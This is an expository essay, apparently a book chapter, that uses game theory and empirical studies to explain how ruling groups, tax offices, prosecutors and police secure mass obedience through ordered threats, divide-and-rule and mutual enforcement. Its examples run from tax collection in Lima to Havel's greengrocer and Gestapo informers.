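Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, proved the general result for a tax office. Everyone owes the office an amount *D*, but it has enough staff to audit only a share *α* of them. It lets everyone settle in advance for a set price and audits only people who refuse. Anyone it audits pays the full *D*. If it picks whom to audit at random, then any price between *αD* and *D* has two equilibria, one in which everybody settles and one in which nobody does. In the example *D* is 100 and *α* is 5 per cent, so the same holds for any demand whose burden on a subject is between 5 and 100. If everyone knows the order of audits beforehand, the only outcome is that everybody settles.

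The proof goes down the list one person at a time. Game theorists call an option dominated if another option is better whatever other people do. Refusing is dominated for the person at the top of the list, because the office can always audit at least one person and will start with him. Once everyone can rule out his refusal, the second person is certain to be audited if he refuses, so refusing is a mistake for him as well. The same reasoning applies to each person after him, down to person *N*. The argument holds for any capacity of at least one audit, so a single audit would be enough for any number of people.

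However, one refusal near the top of the list can remove the deterrent for everyone below. If the office can audit only one person and the first on the list forgets to pay, everybody behind him is safe. Chassang and colleagues therefore include a share *q* of people who never comply, perhaps because they have no money or haven't heard about the demand.

Suppose one subject in ten never obeys. The first 50 on the list still face certain punishment if they disobey, and 45 of them obey. Punishing the other five leaves 45 punishments, enough to threaten the next 45 people. Four or five of these will not obey either, so about 40 punishments remain for the people after them. Each batch is a tenth smaller than the one before, and the batches add up to 500 people. By then the group has used all its punishments on the 50 who never obey. The 500 at the bottom of the list know this and disobey safely.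 In a large population, the threat reaches the first *α*/*q* of the ranking, here 5 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or half. To reach everybody, the group must be able to punish at least as many people as will never obey.

In a population of 1,000, chance moves the cut-off a little past number 500, because someone just past that point can't be sure that 50 people ahead of him will fail to obey. Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl (2023), in *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering*, calculated the cut-off in a model of traffic fines that some drivers forget to pay. They had a practical reason, since Prague drops well over 100,000 minor traffic cases every year because time runs out. By their formula, the threat in the example deters people up to about number 550. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 moves the cut-off only to about 650, because people further down are almost certain that the group will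 never get to them.

With a penalty of 1,000, random punishment would work better than a published list. Even if everybody disobeyed, each subject would lose 50 on average, so all 900 who can obey would. People at the bottom of a published list know they are safe, and a group that can be as cruel as it likes has no reason to let them know. A list is most useful to a group that can punish only a few people, and not very severely.

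With a penalty of 100, the comparison between random punishment and the list is closer. If the 900 expect one another to obey, anyone who joined the 100 others in disobeying would have about a 50 per cent chance of being punished, so random punishment keeps all 900 obedient. But if each expects the rest to disobey, nobody obeys. Under the list, just under 500 subjects obey, whatever they expect of one another.

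The group can control more people by choosing carefully whom to threaten first. Suppose that 2 per cent of one half of the population never obey, and 18 per cent of the other half. If the group starts with the compliant half, it uses only 10 of its 50 punishments there, and the remaining 40 are enough for another 222 people, for a total of 722. If it starts with the stubborn half, it runs out of punishments after 278 people. Chassang and colleagues recommend starting with the people who are most likely to give in and have the most to hand over. Real ruling groups often start with their boldest opponents. This may waste punishments, but it may also stop those opponents from organising everyone else, which the model doesn't account for.

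### People who do not reason twenty steps ahead

Subject 1,000 obeys only if he can follow 20 steps of reasoning and trusts everyone ahead of him on the list to have followed their own. Chassang and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that in many games most people manage fewer than two steps. If every subject stopped after two, the list would deter only the first 100.

The experimenters tested this on 800 Americans recruited online in 2020, who played in groups of ten. Each player had 100 points and owed all of them. Players could settle for 80 points at the start of a round, and the amount rose to 92 over the next 30 seconds. The experimenters blocked two players in each group from settling. At the end they audited two of the players who had not settled and took all 100 points from each. Because they could audit 20 per cent of the group and had blocked 20 per cent from settling, *α*/*q*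 was 1, and the theory predicted that nearly everyone who could settle would do so.

| What the players knew | Share who settled, among those able to |
|---|---|
| Audits would be random | 47.7% |
| Their own place in a fixed order | 54.4% |
| Also how many in their group had settled | 59.6% |
| Also their current place, counting only people who had not settled | 66.6% |

An announced order increased obedience, but a third of the players held out even when they could see their exact place in it. Contrary to the theory, the random groups did not divide into obedient and defiant ones, and about half of the players settled overall.

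Seeing their current place helped players by making their decisions easier. As people ahead of him settled, a player moved up to first or second place, where he only had to notice that an audit was certain. Players who could see their current place did not reason any further ahead than players who knew only their original place. When Chassang and colleagues compared decisions of similar difficulty, both groups settled at about the same rate.

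The threat in this experiment was mild. A player who settled to avoid an audit saved 8 to 20 points out of 100, while a subject in the example saves 80 by obeying. Ruling groups usually threaten something far worse than what they demand, so they may get more obedience than the experimenters did, but an online game played for a few dollars can't show how much more.

A ruling group can also threaten its subjects in batches. It tells the first 50 to obey by Friday, and once they have, it threatens the next 50. Each person then has to believe only the threat addressed to him, without reasoning about what the others will do. Kleiman calls this strategy "dynamic concentration."

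The same three economists tested this on real taxpayers in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024). They worked with Jesús María, a fairly prosperous district of Lima, where 13,432 people were late with their property taxes in 2021. The district could take money directly from about 400 bank accounts a month. Half of the taxpayers went through the usual procedure, in which most received a legal warning and then heard little for months. In the other half, the district gave the 400 people at the top of a ranking a deadline, on average six weeks away, and promised to take the money if they missed it. As people paid, others moved up into the top group.

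Over five months the district collected 9.2 per cent more from the taxpayers it threatened in order, or 7.5 per cent more after correcting for a few very large payments. It seized money almost equally often in both halves, 533 and 531 times. Kapon and colleagues believe this was the first field test of the idea. The district adopted a simpler version of the method.

The gain was modest, partly because people also responded strongly to the legal warnings, even though the district seldom enforced them. This suggests that many taxpayers did not calculate their risk the way the theory assumes. The district told people at the bottom of the ranking what they owed but gave them no deadline, and they became slightly less likely to pay, as one would expect if a low place on the list is reassuring.

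If each batch takes six weeks, a ruling group would need more than two years to get through 20 batches. It can go faster by threatening more people at a time than it could punish. Kapon and colleagues imagine a city that can punish 20 people every ten days for 50 days. If the city threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100 people. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60 per cent pay, it collects from 150 people and can still punish the 20 in each batch who don't pay.

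Johnson (2015), in *Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment*, found in computer simulations that the method works even when people are not very rational. His 200 players all began by refusing to cooperate, and they often made choices that were bad for them. When the few who came to cooperate punished all the others equally, each usually received too little punishment to matter. Johnson then had them punish a player only if the one just ahead of her in line was already cooperating. Cooperation spread down the line at much lower levels of punishment, and it held up well when he moved a quarter of the players to random places. Johnson was thinking of climate agreements between countries, but the procedure would work as well for a ruler whose demands benefit only himself.

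### Prosecutors and gangs

American prosecutors have time to take only a few of their cases to trial, yet a large majority of defendants plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Prisoners’ (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, explain this with the same reasoning. If all defendants insisted on a trial, the prosecutor would have to drop most of the charges or offer much better terms. But the defendants she most wants to convict know she will find time to try them, so they plead guilty. She can then turn to the next most important cases.

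The threat works only if the defendants know the prosecutor's priorities, but she doesn't need to publish them, because defendants can infer them from the seriousness of the charges. A man charged with murder knows that she will put his case ahead of any theft. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that clarity can replace resources, so a prosecutor who can hold very few trials should make her priorities as clear as possible.

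Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar offer this as an explanation and do not test it. Many defendants may plead guilty simply because the evidence against them is strong. They also point out that the number of trials a prosecutor can afford is not fixed. If defendants stopped pleading guilty, the state would probably pay for more trials or make them cheaper. A ruling group facing widespread disobedience might likewise hire more police, so subjects who count its present jail cells may underestimate how many people it can punish.

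Police have used priority orders deliberately. Under Operation Ceasefire in Boston in the mid-1990s, gang members were summoned to meetings and told that the police would concentrate on the first gang to commit a murder. The police didn't need to rank the gangs by name, because whichever killed first would become the top priority. Chassang and colleagues cite this as a practical use of the principle that the killing doesn't start if no gang wants to be first.

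Many other cities copied the approach, now known as focused deterrence. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019), in *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, reviewed 24 evaluations, all but one from the United States. Nineteen reported at least one notable fall in crime. Together, the evaluations showed a moderate reduction, largest for programmes aimed at gangs and smallest for those aimed at street drug markets.

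None of the 24 evaluations assigned places or people to the programme at random, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. The search for studies ended in October 2015. The programmes also offered offenders help with jobs, housing and drug treatment, and clergy and relatives urged them to stop, so Braga and colleagues can't say how much of the reduction came from the threat. The police faced only a small number of offenders, whose neighbours often wanted the shooting to end. A ruling group that most people want gone can't expect the same help from the public.

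### When enforcers cannot tell who disobeyed

A ruling group often doesn't know who painted a slogan or hid a sack of grain, whereas tax offices know who has not paid and prosecutors know whom they have charged. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* notes that deterrence depends on the authorities' ability to detect offenders, or at least on offenders' belief that the authorities can detect them.

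In the example, suppose the group identifies only one disobedient subject in ten. With a penalty of 100, even the person at the top of the list loses an average of 10 by disobeying. He would lose 20 by obeying, so he disobeys, and the chain never starts. To deter him, the group has to identify more than one disobedient subject in five.

Punishing innocent people by mistake is just as damaging. If the group also punishes 10 per cent of the people who obeyed, a person who obeys loses 30 on average, and the group has to identify more than 30 per cent of the disobedient. Deterrence depends on the difference between a guilty person's chance of punishment and an innocent person's. With a harsher penalty, a smaller difference is enough, but the chances must still differ. This is one reason rulers want registers, informers and, more recently, AI systems that can identify people by their faces.

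### What to announce and what to hide

The theorem requires the order to be common knowledge. If subject 51 has read the list but thinks that the first 50 have not, he may expect them to disobey and use up the group's capacity to punish, and then he has no reason to obey.

Publishing the order in which victims will be targeted can also backfire. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) studies an aggressor with two possible victims who can beat him only by fighting together. When he attacks the first, the second does not know whether he has a particular quarrel with that victim or will attack her next. Suppose she would lose 100 if conquered and 30 by fighting, and the aggressor would still win 40 per cent of the time against both victims. She would then lose 70 on average by joining the fight, so she stays out if she thinks the chance that she is next is below 70 per cent.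 The first victim sees that he would be fighting alone and surrenders. If the second victim knew that she was next, both would fight.

An unexpected result of the model is that aggression that does more harm to the attacker can divide his victims more effectively. When his attack breaks a rule that everyone expected him to respect, onlookers can more easily believe he had a special reason that doesn't apply to them.

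According to Che and colleagues, uncertainty about who is next keeps victims from uniting, but in the 1,000-subject example, knowing who is next has that effect. The difference is whether submission protects the victim. A taxpayer who pays is safe, but a rival whom the rulers intend to destroy gains nothing by staying quiet, so knowing that he is next gives him a reason to fight. The same rulers may therefore do well to publish the order in which they will pursue unpaid taxes but hide the order in which they will arrest their opponents.

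A small ruling group may also do well to hide how strong it is. In 1787, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison whose inmates could see neither the guards nor one another. *How Jeremy Bentham would defend against coordinated attacks* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2015) models a prison in which a revolt succeeds if the rebels outnumber the guards. If the prisoners can agree on a plan, a warden who wants to be sure of preventing a breakout needs as many guards as prisoners. If they can't agree on a plan but can see how many guards there are, he needs fewer, although the number still grows with the number of prisoners. If they can neither agree on a plan nor see the guards, a warden with many prisoners can almost always prevent a breakout with one guard on duty or none.

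In the model, each prisoner almost never revolts, because prisoners know that the warden would hire more guards if enough of them were likely to revolt to have a good chance of success. A ruling group can hide how many punishments it can carry out while publishing the order in which it will punish people. The theorem requires subjects to know the order and to be sure that the group can carry out at least one punishment, but they do not need to know how many.

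### Whether the group will carry out the threat

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest assume that the dictator with one bullet always carries out his threat. But if he shoots someone for refusing, he has no bullet left for anyone else, so he may prefer not to fire. A subject who realises this has little reason to fear him. A police force has less of this problem because it can make another 50 arrests next year. Once its cells are full, though, everyone else can disobey safely until some of them are empty again.

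Punishing people can also hurt the group that does it. Chassang and colleagues assume that auditors are paid whether or not they have anyone to audit, so using them costs nothing extra. A ruling group with a standing police force likewise loses little by punishing a farm labourer. But if the first name on its list is the only engineer who can run the power station, punishing him hurts the group too, and he knows it. A group that wants people to believe its list should leave such names off or put them near the bottom.

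To address this problem in Lima, Kapon and colleagues chose a district that had granted no tax amnesties for two years, and they gave taxpayers clear deadlines so that a broken promise would be easy to notice. A dictator has fewer ways to commit himself to his threats. No court can make him follow his own list, and he may be tempted to skip a friend or pardon someone for a bribe. A reputation for toughness may help him, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that it cannot make people believe in punishments they know he lacks the resources to carry out. He also has to act in time, which is harder when a protest is growing by the hour.

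### Agreements to refuse

The 1,000 subjects could escape by insuring one another. Each would pay 5 into a fund and disobey, and the fund would give 100 to each of the 50 people the group punished. Each subject would then lose 5 instead of 20. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest find that the advantage of threats over rewards disappears when those threatened can agree on a common plan and compensate one another.

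Sychrovsky and colleagues consider drivers who agree not to pay their fines and to share the cost of any punishments. Afterwards, a driver who has escaped punishment would do better to leave without paying his share. If the authorities have punished every member, each would have done better to pay the fine in the first place. The agreement therefore fails unless somebody can force its members to keep it.

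Collecting the money in advance removes the temptation to leave afterwards, but not the temptation to free ride. With a published list, everyone knows that the fund will go to subjects 1 to 50. Subject 700 is safe as long as they keep refusing, so he wants them to have the money, but he would prefer other people to pay. If too many think like him, the fund falls short, the first 50 obey, and the threat moves down the list again. The fund also works only for losses that money can make good, such as fines, so a ruling group that expects such funds has a reason to kill people instead of fining them.

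Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe how a similar plan would fail among defendants. Suppose their lawyers ask each of them to sign a promise never to plead guilty. If everyone signed, the prosecutor would have to drop most of the cases, so most defendants would gain. But the defendants at the top of her list for trial would lose, so they refuse to sign. The next group then moves to the top and refuses too.

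An organisation that can sacrifice some of its members may succeed where separate individuals fail. Public defenders, whom the state pays to represent poor defendants, have occasionally gone on "strike" by taking all their cases to trial. One in New York recalled that prosecutors once began to treat forgery as worse than robbery, but stopped when they found that forgery defendants would no longer plead guilty to serious charges. A Manhattan prosecutor thought that such strikes would collapse after a few defendants received stiff sentences. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar add that the strikes break a lawyer's duty to each client, and that the state could end them by closing the public defender's office and hiring separate lawyers.

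## How subjects are set against one another

Subjects can refuse a demand together only if they want the same thing and trust one another not to turn on whoever refuses. A ruling group can undermine either condition. In divide-and-rule, it treats some subjects better than others, so that the favoured ones would lose something if the rest rebelled. This weakens when favoured subjects side with the victims. In mutual enforcement, subjects punish one another for disobeying, even though all of them may suffer equally under the same rule. That arrangement weakens when people stop expecting their neighbours to punish them.

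### Paying one group with another's money

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, described restraining a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens whom the ruler can treat unequally. In his model, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can take property from either or both. The attempt fails only if both groups resist, and a group that resists suffers losses whether or not it succeeds.

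Cason and Mui (2012) used a version of the model in a laboratory for *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. In that version, group A loses 6 points when the ruler takes from it. Three of those points are wasted, and the ruler gives 1 of the remaining 3 to group B.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler takes nothing | 6 | 8 | 8 |
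| He takes from A, and neither group resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| He takes from A, and only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| He takes from A, and only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| He takes from A, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| He takes from both, and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| He takes from both, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A ruler who takes from both groups, A and B, gives them a shared reason to resist. Each would resist if it expected the other to, because it would then have 7 points instead of 2. If he takes only from A and gives B 1 point, B does best by staying out. It has 9 points if it does nothing, 8 if it resists alone and 7 if it helps A to win. A can work this out, so it doesn't lose a point by resisting alone, and the ruler is safe.

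Weingast's solution depends on the groups facing the same ruler year after year. Suppose B expects that if it abandons A once, neither group will ever resist again and the ruler will take from both. B loses 2 points this year if it helps A, but loses 6 points in every later year if it doesn't. B should therefore help if it values next year's income at more than a quarter of this year's. A ruler who expects B to help leaves both groups alone. Weingast thought that groups in such different positions would find it hard to settle on this plan by themselves. He applied the model to pacts between elites and to the English Revolution of 1688–89.

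Cason and Mui point out that a ruler can also remember the past. If B helps A this year, the ruler can make B the victim next year and offer A the gift. Even if B is disgusted by A's treatment and willing to lose money to stop it, B may keep quiet because it can't be sure that A would return the favour.

### Students who could send one message

To see how people behave in this position, Cason and Mui put 522 students in the United States and Australia into groups of three, with one as the ruler and two as subjects. The instructions used neutral words, and the students kept the money they earned. Some students met new partners in every round, while others stayed in the same group for 50 rounds, eight rounds, or a random number that averaged eight. In some sessions, the two subjects could tell each other which choice they intended to make, but nothing else, before deciding whether to resist.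 These messages were not binding, and the ruler could not see them.

After the first 20 rounds, rulers took from at least one subject in these shares of rounds:

| How long groups stayed together | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| A random number of rounds | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Keeping the same partners clearly reduced the taking only when groups stayed together for all 50 rounds. With a random number of rounds, the small drop from 92.5 to 87.9 per cent could easily be chance. Messages reduced the taking under every arrangement, although the evidence is weaker for the eight-round games. Each figure averages only six or eight sessions, which differed widely. In the sessions with random lengths and no messages, the share ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

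The student rulers soon learned to divide their subjects. Nearly half of all attempts to take from both subjects came in the first ten rounds, and the subjects jointly defeated 69 per cent of those early attempts. After that, about 95 per cent of the taking was from one subject at a time. Rulers also punished favoured subjects who took the victim's side. In 22 of the eight-round games where the ruler went on taking most of the time, the favoured subject resisted in the first round. The ruler then made that subject the victim in 18 of those 22 games.

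Cason and Mui also ran sessions in which they shuffled the subjects' labels every round, so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted. Favoured subjects resisted 30.2 per cent of the time in these sessions, compared with 12.8 per cent when the ruler could identify them, and successful joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Nothing else had changed, so fear of becoming the next victim must have kept many favoured subjects from resisting.

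The favoured subject's message mattered much more than the victim's. Across all the sessions with messages, the two subjects defeated the ruler in 59 per cent of cases when both had announced that they would resist, but in about 2 per cent when only the victim had. Everyone expects a victim to want help, so others learn little from his message. A favoured subject who cares only about money has no reason to offer help, so when one does offer it, the victim learns that he is probably sincere.

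This gives a ruler who divides his subjects a reason to listen in on them. Cason and Mui mention China's then-new requirement that microblog users register under their real names. Their experiment probably makes resistance look easier than it is. A student who resisted alone lost 1 point and perhaps his favoured position, while a real subject may lose his life. Two people who can exchange a message are also much easier to organise than two ethnic groups.

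### Fear of the other group's leader

In Weingast's game, the favoured group gains from the ruler's conduct, but Padró i Miquel (2007), in *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies*, explains how a ruler can keep his supporters even while he makes them poorer. Each of two ethnic groups knows that a leader from the other would exploit it more heavily than its own does. The country has no settled procedure for replacing a leader, so a group that removes its leader may end up ruled by the other group's. Supporters put up with a corrupt leader because they fear an equally corrupt one who favours the other group.

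An invented example shows how much such a leader can take. Each group earns 100 a year, and a leader from the rival group would take 75 of it. If a group drops its own leader, nobody collects its taxes that year. The rivals then have an even chance of seizing power for the next four years. If they fail, a new leader from the same group takes over and charges the same taxes as the old one. Dropping a leader who takes 50 saves the group 50 that year but brings an even chance of paying 25 more in each of the next four years, an average loss of 50. Fifty is therefore the most that the group's own leader can take without losing its support. If the rivals would take only 45, the limit would fall to 30.

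The worse either leader treats the other group, the more that group's own leader can take from it. Each leader therefore has little reason to calm his supporters' fear of the other group.

If fear of the other group protects bad leaders, a guarantee that the next leader will come from the same group should weaken them. Anderson and Francois, in *Reservations and the Politics of Fear*, tested this in Indian villages, where the law reserves some political offices for members of particular groups. They found that reserving an office improved village government, except when the group it was reserved for was extremely powerful or extremely weak. Village councils are very different from dictatorships, though, and a villager who stops supporting his leader risks much less than a dictator's subject does.

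A ruler may not need to pay anyone for loyalty. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, 2004) models a ruler who robs every group but falls only if several of them agree to remove him. He promises that if one group proposes this, he will tax it heavily and give the money to whichever group could complete the revolt but refuses to join. Suppose he takes 20 from each of two groups, A and B, and both must act to depose him. If A calls for a revolt, he takes another 30 from A and offers it to B. B would save 20 by joining the revolt but gains 30 by refusing, so it refuses. A foresees this and never proposes a revolt, so the ruler never has to pay B.

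The offer to B costs the ruler nothing when it works, unlike the rewards that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest contrasted with threats. B collects the money only if A rebels, and A doesn't. Because B remains as poor as A and has never received a bribe, an observer might conclude that the ruler had done nothing to divide them.

He does have to convince A that he could pay. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that foreign aid and income from natural resources help such rulers by providing money to buy off opponents. One of their examples is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Congo for more than thirty years.

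Subjects sometimes want the ruler to punish other subjects. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, considers wealthy elites who compete with one another and need somebody to discipline those who break their agreements. If they all obey a threat that serves them, the ruler rarely has to carry it out, and it becomes more credible. They can also all defy a threat they dislike, and enforcing it may then do the ruler more harm than good. These elites can choose which threats to support because they can act together. Subjects who can't act together may end up enforcing a threat that none of them wants.

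### A sign in every window

In his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The sign was delivered with his vegetables. He has no interest in the slogan, but he displays it because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he refused. If he took it down, he would lose his job as shop manager, and his children might not get into university. Havel stressed that most of the people who punished him would be protecting themselves, as he was when he put up the sign, and would not act from conviction. His sign also helps show other shopkeepers what is expected of them.

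Suppose three shopkeepers, Anna, Ben and Carl, all dislike the sign. Each loses 2 points a week in self-respect by displaying it. A shopkeeper also loses 5 points for each neighbour who shuns him, and 1 point in lost business for each person he shuns. Each expects the others to shun anyone who doesn't display the sign, and anyone who keeps dealing with a person he should have shunned.

Anna would save 2 points by taking her sign down, but she would lose 10 when Ben and Carl shunned her. Ben agrees with Anna about the sign and would be sorry to shun her. He would lose 1 point by shunning her, but 10 if Anna and Carl shunned him for refusing. (Anna might join in to get back into favour.) Ben therefore shuns her if he thinks the chance of being punished for refusing is more than 10 per cent. Carl is in the same position.

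All three signs stay up, and nobody has to shun anyone. Together the shopkeepers lose 6 points a week. If they stopped expecting one another to shun people, they could all take their signs down and lose nothing. Unlike group B in Weingast's game, none of the shopkeepers profits from the others' obedience, and the ruling group doesn't have to favour anyone.

In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* (1976), the American economist George Akerlof used this kind of punishment to explain how caste rules could survive. In his model, custom reserves certain jobs for certain castes. Anyone who breaks the custom becomes an outcaste, and so does anyone who trades with the offender. An employer could make money by giving a skilled job to a capable worker from the wrong caste, but his customers would leave him to avoid becoming outcastes, even if they didn't care who made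 the goods. The rules hold as long as people expect this punishment, whatever anyone thinks of them.

Ordinary competition doesn't end the custom, because an employer who ignores it has nobody to sell to. Akerlof's rule breakers need to be numerous enough to live by trading with one another. Ben and Carl could likewise protect Anna by continuing to deal with her and with each other, but neither wants to do so alone. The model shows that caste rules could survive without anyone believing in them, though real caste systems have also relied on sincere belief and on violence by people who profit from them.

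### Threats made through somebody else

A powerful person can also use mutual enforcement to force a bargain on someone. In *One Kind of Power* (1986), the Indian economist Kaushik Basu described a landlord who offers a labourer very poor terms. The labourer would refuse if he had only the landlord to consider, but the landlord tells him that the village merchant will stop selling to him if he does. The merchant has no quarrel with the labourer, but would go along because the landlord is a better customer and would otherwise take his business elsewhere.

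Suppose the labourer would lose 4 by accepting the landlord's terms and 10 by refusing them, because the merchant would then stop selling to him. He accepts, and the landlord never has to speak to the merchant. By Nozick's test, the landlord's offer is a threat, because the labourer could normally expect to buy from the merchant whether or not he worked for the landlord, and refusing the job now leaves him worse off than that. Somebody who looked only at the contract between landlord and labourer would see a voluntary exchange.

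The landlord's threat works only if the merchant believes the landlord would stop buying from him. Doing so might hurt the landlord too, especially if there is no other shop. Such a threat works best when the person making it can replace his partners more easily than they can replace him, as a ruling group that controls jobs and permits usually can.

Basu's *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* later made a similar argument about law in general. In it, drivers keep to the speed limit because they fear the police, and the police fine speeding drivers because they fear their own superiors, much as Kavka's guards obey the tyrant out of fear of one another. Basu adds that when a group of leaders behaves badly, outsiders shouldn't assume that each of them wants to. He credits Havel with the idea that the leaders of such a state may have no way out either.

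### The last person who refuses to punish

One objection is that people lose something by punishing others, and the threat of further punishment that makes them do it has to end at some point. Suppose the authorities plan to demolish the three shops after ten weeks. In week ten, Ben has no reason to shun Anna for an empty window, because there will be no week eleven in which anyone can shun him for refusing. The same is true of the other shopkeepers, so nobody will shun anyone in week ten. But people would shun offenders in week nine only because they feared being shunned in week ten, so nobody will do it in week nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so the shopkeepers can all take their signs down in the first week.

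The argument works only if people know which week is the last, and in ordinary life they rarely do. As long as Ben thinks another week is likely enough, he has a reason to shun Anna. The shopkeepers would also have to reason ten steps ahead, and experiments cited by Chassang and colleagues suggest that few people do. This reply shows how mutual enforcement can continue once people expect it, but it does not explain how they came to expect it, because three empty windows and no shunning would be just as stable.

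Another reply is that the chain may end with somebody who wants the rule. If the ruling group can punish even one shopkeeper a week, it can announce that it will go after anyone who keeps dealing with Anna. Ben then has a reason to shun her even in the last week. The group still punishes at most one person a week, and its subjects carry out the rest of the punishment by shunning. This seems the most realistic account of how such a system begins, and it agrees with Hume's view that fear alone could not create an authority.

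A greater weakness is that people can't punish a failure to punish unless they notice it. Anyone walking down the street can see an empty window, but it's much harder to tell whether Ben has stopped dealing with Anna or now buys from her after dark. Ben can also claim he never noticed her window. Rulers can reduce this problem by making people punish offenders in public, where others can easily see who doesn't take part. For example, they can require people to speak against a colleague at a meeting or sign a letter condemning him.

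### Enforcing a rule to look sincere

People may also punish others to hide their own doubts. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, 2005) uses a computer model to examine how this could spread. In the model, a few fanatics support a norm that a large majority privately opposes. Opponents follow the norm if their neighbours press them enough, and under still more pressure they start pressing their neighbours to follow it too.

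When everyone could observe everyone else, the fanatics were too small a share of the population to start a chain reaction, but when people responded only to their immediate neighbours, the norm could take hold in one place and spread. Ten fanatics among 1,000 people are 1 per cent. But if two of them live next to a man with eight neighbours, they are a quarter of the people he sees. Once he gives in and starts pressing others, his neighbours face more pressure than the fanatics could have applied alone.

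Centola, Willer and Macy also found that a few ties between distant parts of the population could stop the norm from spreading by exposing people to others who were not enforcing it. A ruling group that wants its subjects to police one another therefore has a reason to keep them from learning how people behave elsewhere. The simulations show only that such a chain reaction is possible under the rules the researchers chose.

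*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested whether people who give in to a group's opinion will also criticise someone who doesn't. Participants rated wines in one experiment and an academic text in another, after learning how others had supposedly rated them. Many went along with the group against their own judgement. This is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view other than one's own because of how others are expected to react. The participants then had to evaluate a lone dissenter. Those who had given in to the group publicly criticised him, although his stated opinion was closer to their own.

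In a third experiment, observers took a person who criticised a dissenter to be a more sincere supporter of the group's opinion, which suggests why people do it. Agreement alone could come from fear, so someone who wants others to believe he agrees has a reason to criticise dissenters as well. But his criticism makes the opinion look more popular than it is, so the next doubter feels more pressure to agree.

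These participants risked only looking foolish about wine. A stronger threat should make more people go along, but it could also make observers doubt their sincerity. If everyone knows that the police arrest people for staying silent, condemning a neighbour is no longer strong evidence of what a person believes, and that person may have to do something more extreme to seem sincere.

### Neighbours who went to the Gestapo

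The Gestapo, the political police of Nazi Germany, had too few officers to watch the whole population and relied partly on reports from the public. In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), the historian Robert Gellately studied Gestapo files from Würzburg, including cases in which the police accused Jews and non-Jews of sexual relations or friendship with each other. More than half of these cases began with a report from an ordinary member of the public, and hardly any began with the Gestapo's own observations.

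Reinhard Mann found a lower share in a sample of 825 files from Düsseldorf that covered many kinds of offence. About 26 per cent of the cases began with a report from the public and about 15 per cent with the Gestapo's own observations or informers. Most of the others came from interrogations or from other official and Nazi organisations. Mann attributed 37 per cent of the public's reports to private conflicts and 24 per cent to loyalty to the regime, and could find no motive for the rest.

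Ben shuns Anna because he is afraid, but someone who reports his neighbour to win a quarrel gains from the punishment and would ask for it even if nobody threatened him. Such informers get around the problem of the last person to punish, since the ruling group only has to act on what they tell it. They also help the group identify offenders, which a priority order can't do.

Informers with grudges also accuse innocent people. If a quarrel with the landlady is as dangerous as a joke about the dictator, avoiding jokes offers little protection. The police therefore have to check what informers tell them, which uses up some of the effort that informers save.

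Eric Johnson, in *Nazi Terror* (1999), objected that an emphasis on denunciation makes the Gestapo look too passive. In his account, the Gestapo pursued Jews, Communists and other chosen enemies on its own initiative, while reports from the public mattered more in minor cases against ordinary Germans. The two kinds of policing are compatible, because officers who can rely on neighbours to report petty offences have more time to pursue the people they most want to catch.

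Many Germans supported the Nazi government, so these files can't show how many informers a regime would find if nearly everyone wanted it gone. They suggest that such a regime would still find some, because a person doesn't have to like the police to use them against a neighbour. The files also don't record the people who saw an offence and kept quiet.

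## When violence produces obedience and when it produces resistance

The Gestapo could pick out individuals because people told it what their neighbours had done. A ruling group without such help can still kill, but it will kill many people who obeyed. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built a theory of civil war on this difference in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He calls violence selective when the attackers choose each victim because they suspect him personally, and indiscriminate when they choose victims by a trait they share, such as the village they live in. Even an attack on one carefully chosen village is indiscriminate by this definition, because it treats everybody there alike.

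His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Violence deters people only if those who obey are safer than those who don't.
2. To keep the obedient safe, the attackers need to know who disobeyed.
3. They learn this mainly from local people.
4. Local people inform only if they expect the side they help to stay and protect them from revenge.
5. Where a side has little control, it therefore gets little information, its violence is indiscriminate, and people have little reason to obey it.

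Step 4 is the reason killing is not simply most common where the fighting is heaviest. If a man reports a rebel to a garrison and the garrison leaves in the spring, he must then live among the rebel's friends. Kalyvas predicted that selective violence would be rare where the two sides are evenly matched, because nobody there dares to inform, and common where one side is clearly stronger but still has enemies to find. He found roughly this pattern among villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation.

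Step 3 is the premise most likely to change with technology, since rulers who can identify offenders by digital surveillance need fewer informers.

Step 5 says only that people lose their reason to obey. Whether they gain a reason to resist depends on where else they can go. Suppose a villager wants only to survive and faces these invented chances of dying at the government's hands within a year:

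| The government's violence | He stays at home and obeys | He stays at home and disobeys | He joins the rebels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 1% | 30% | 10% |
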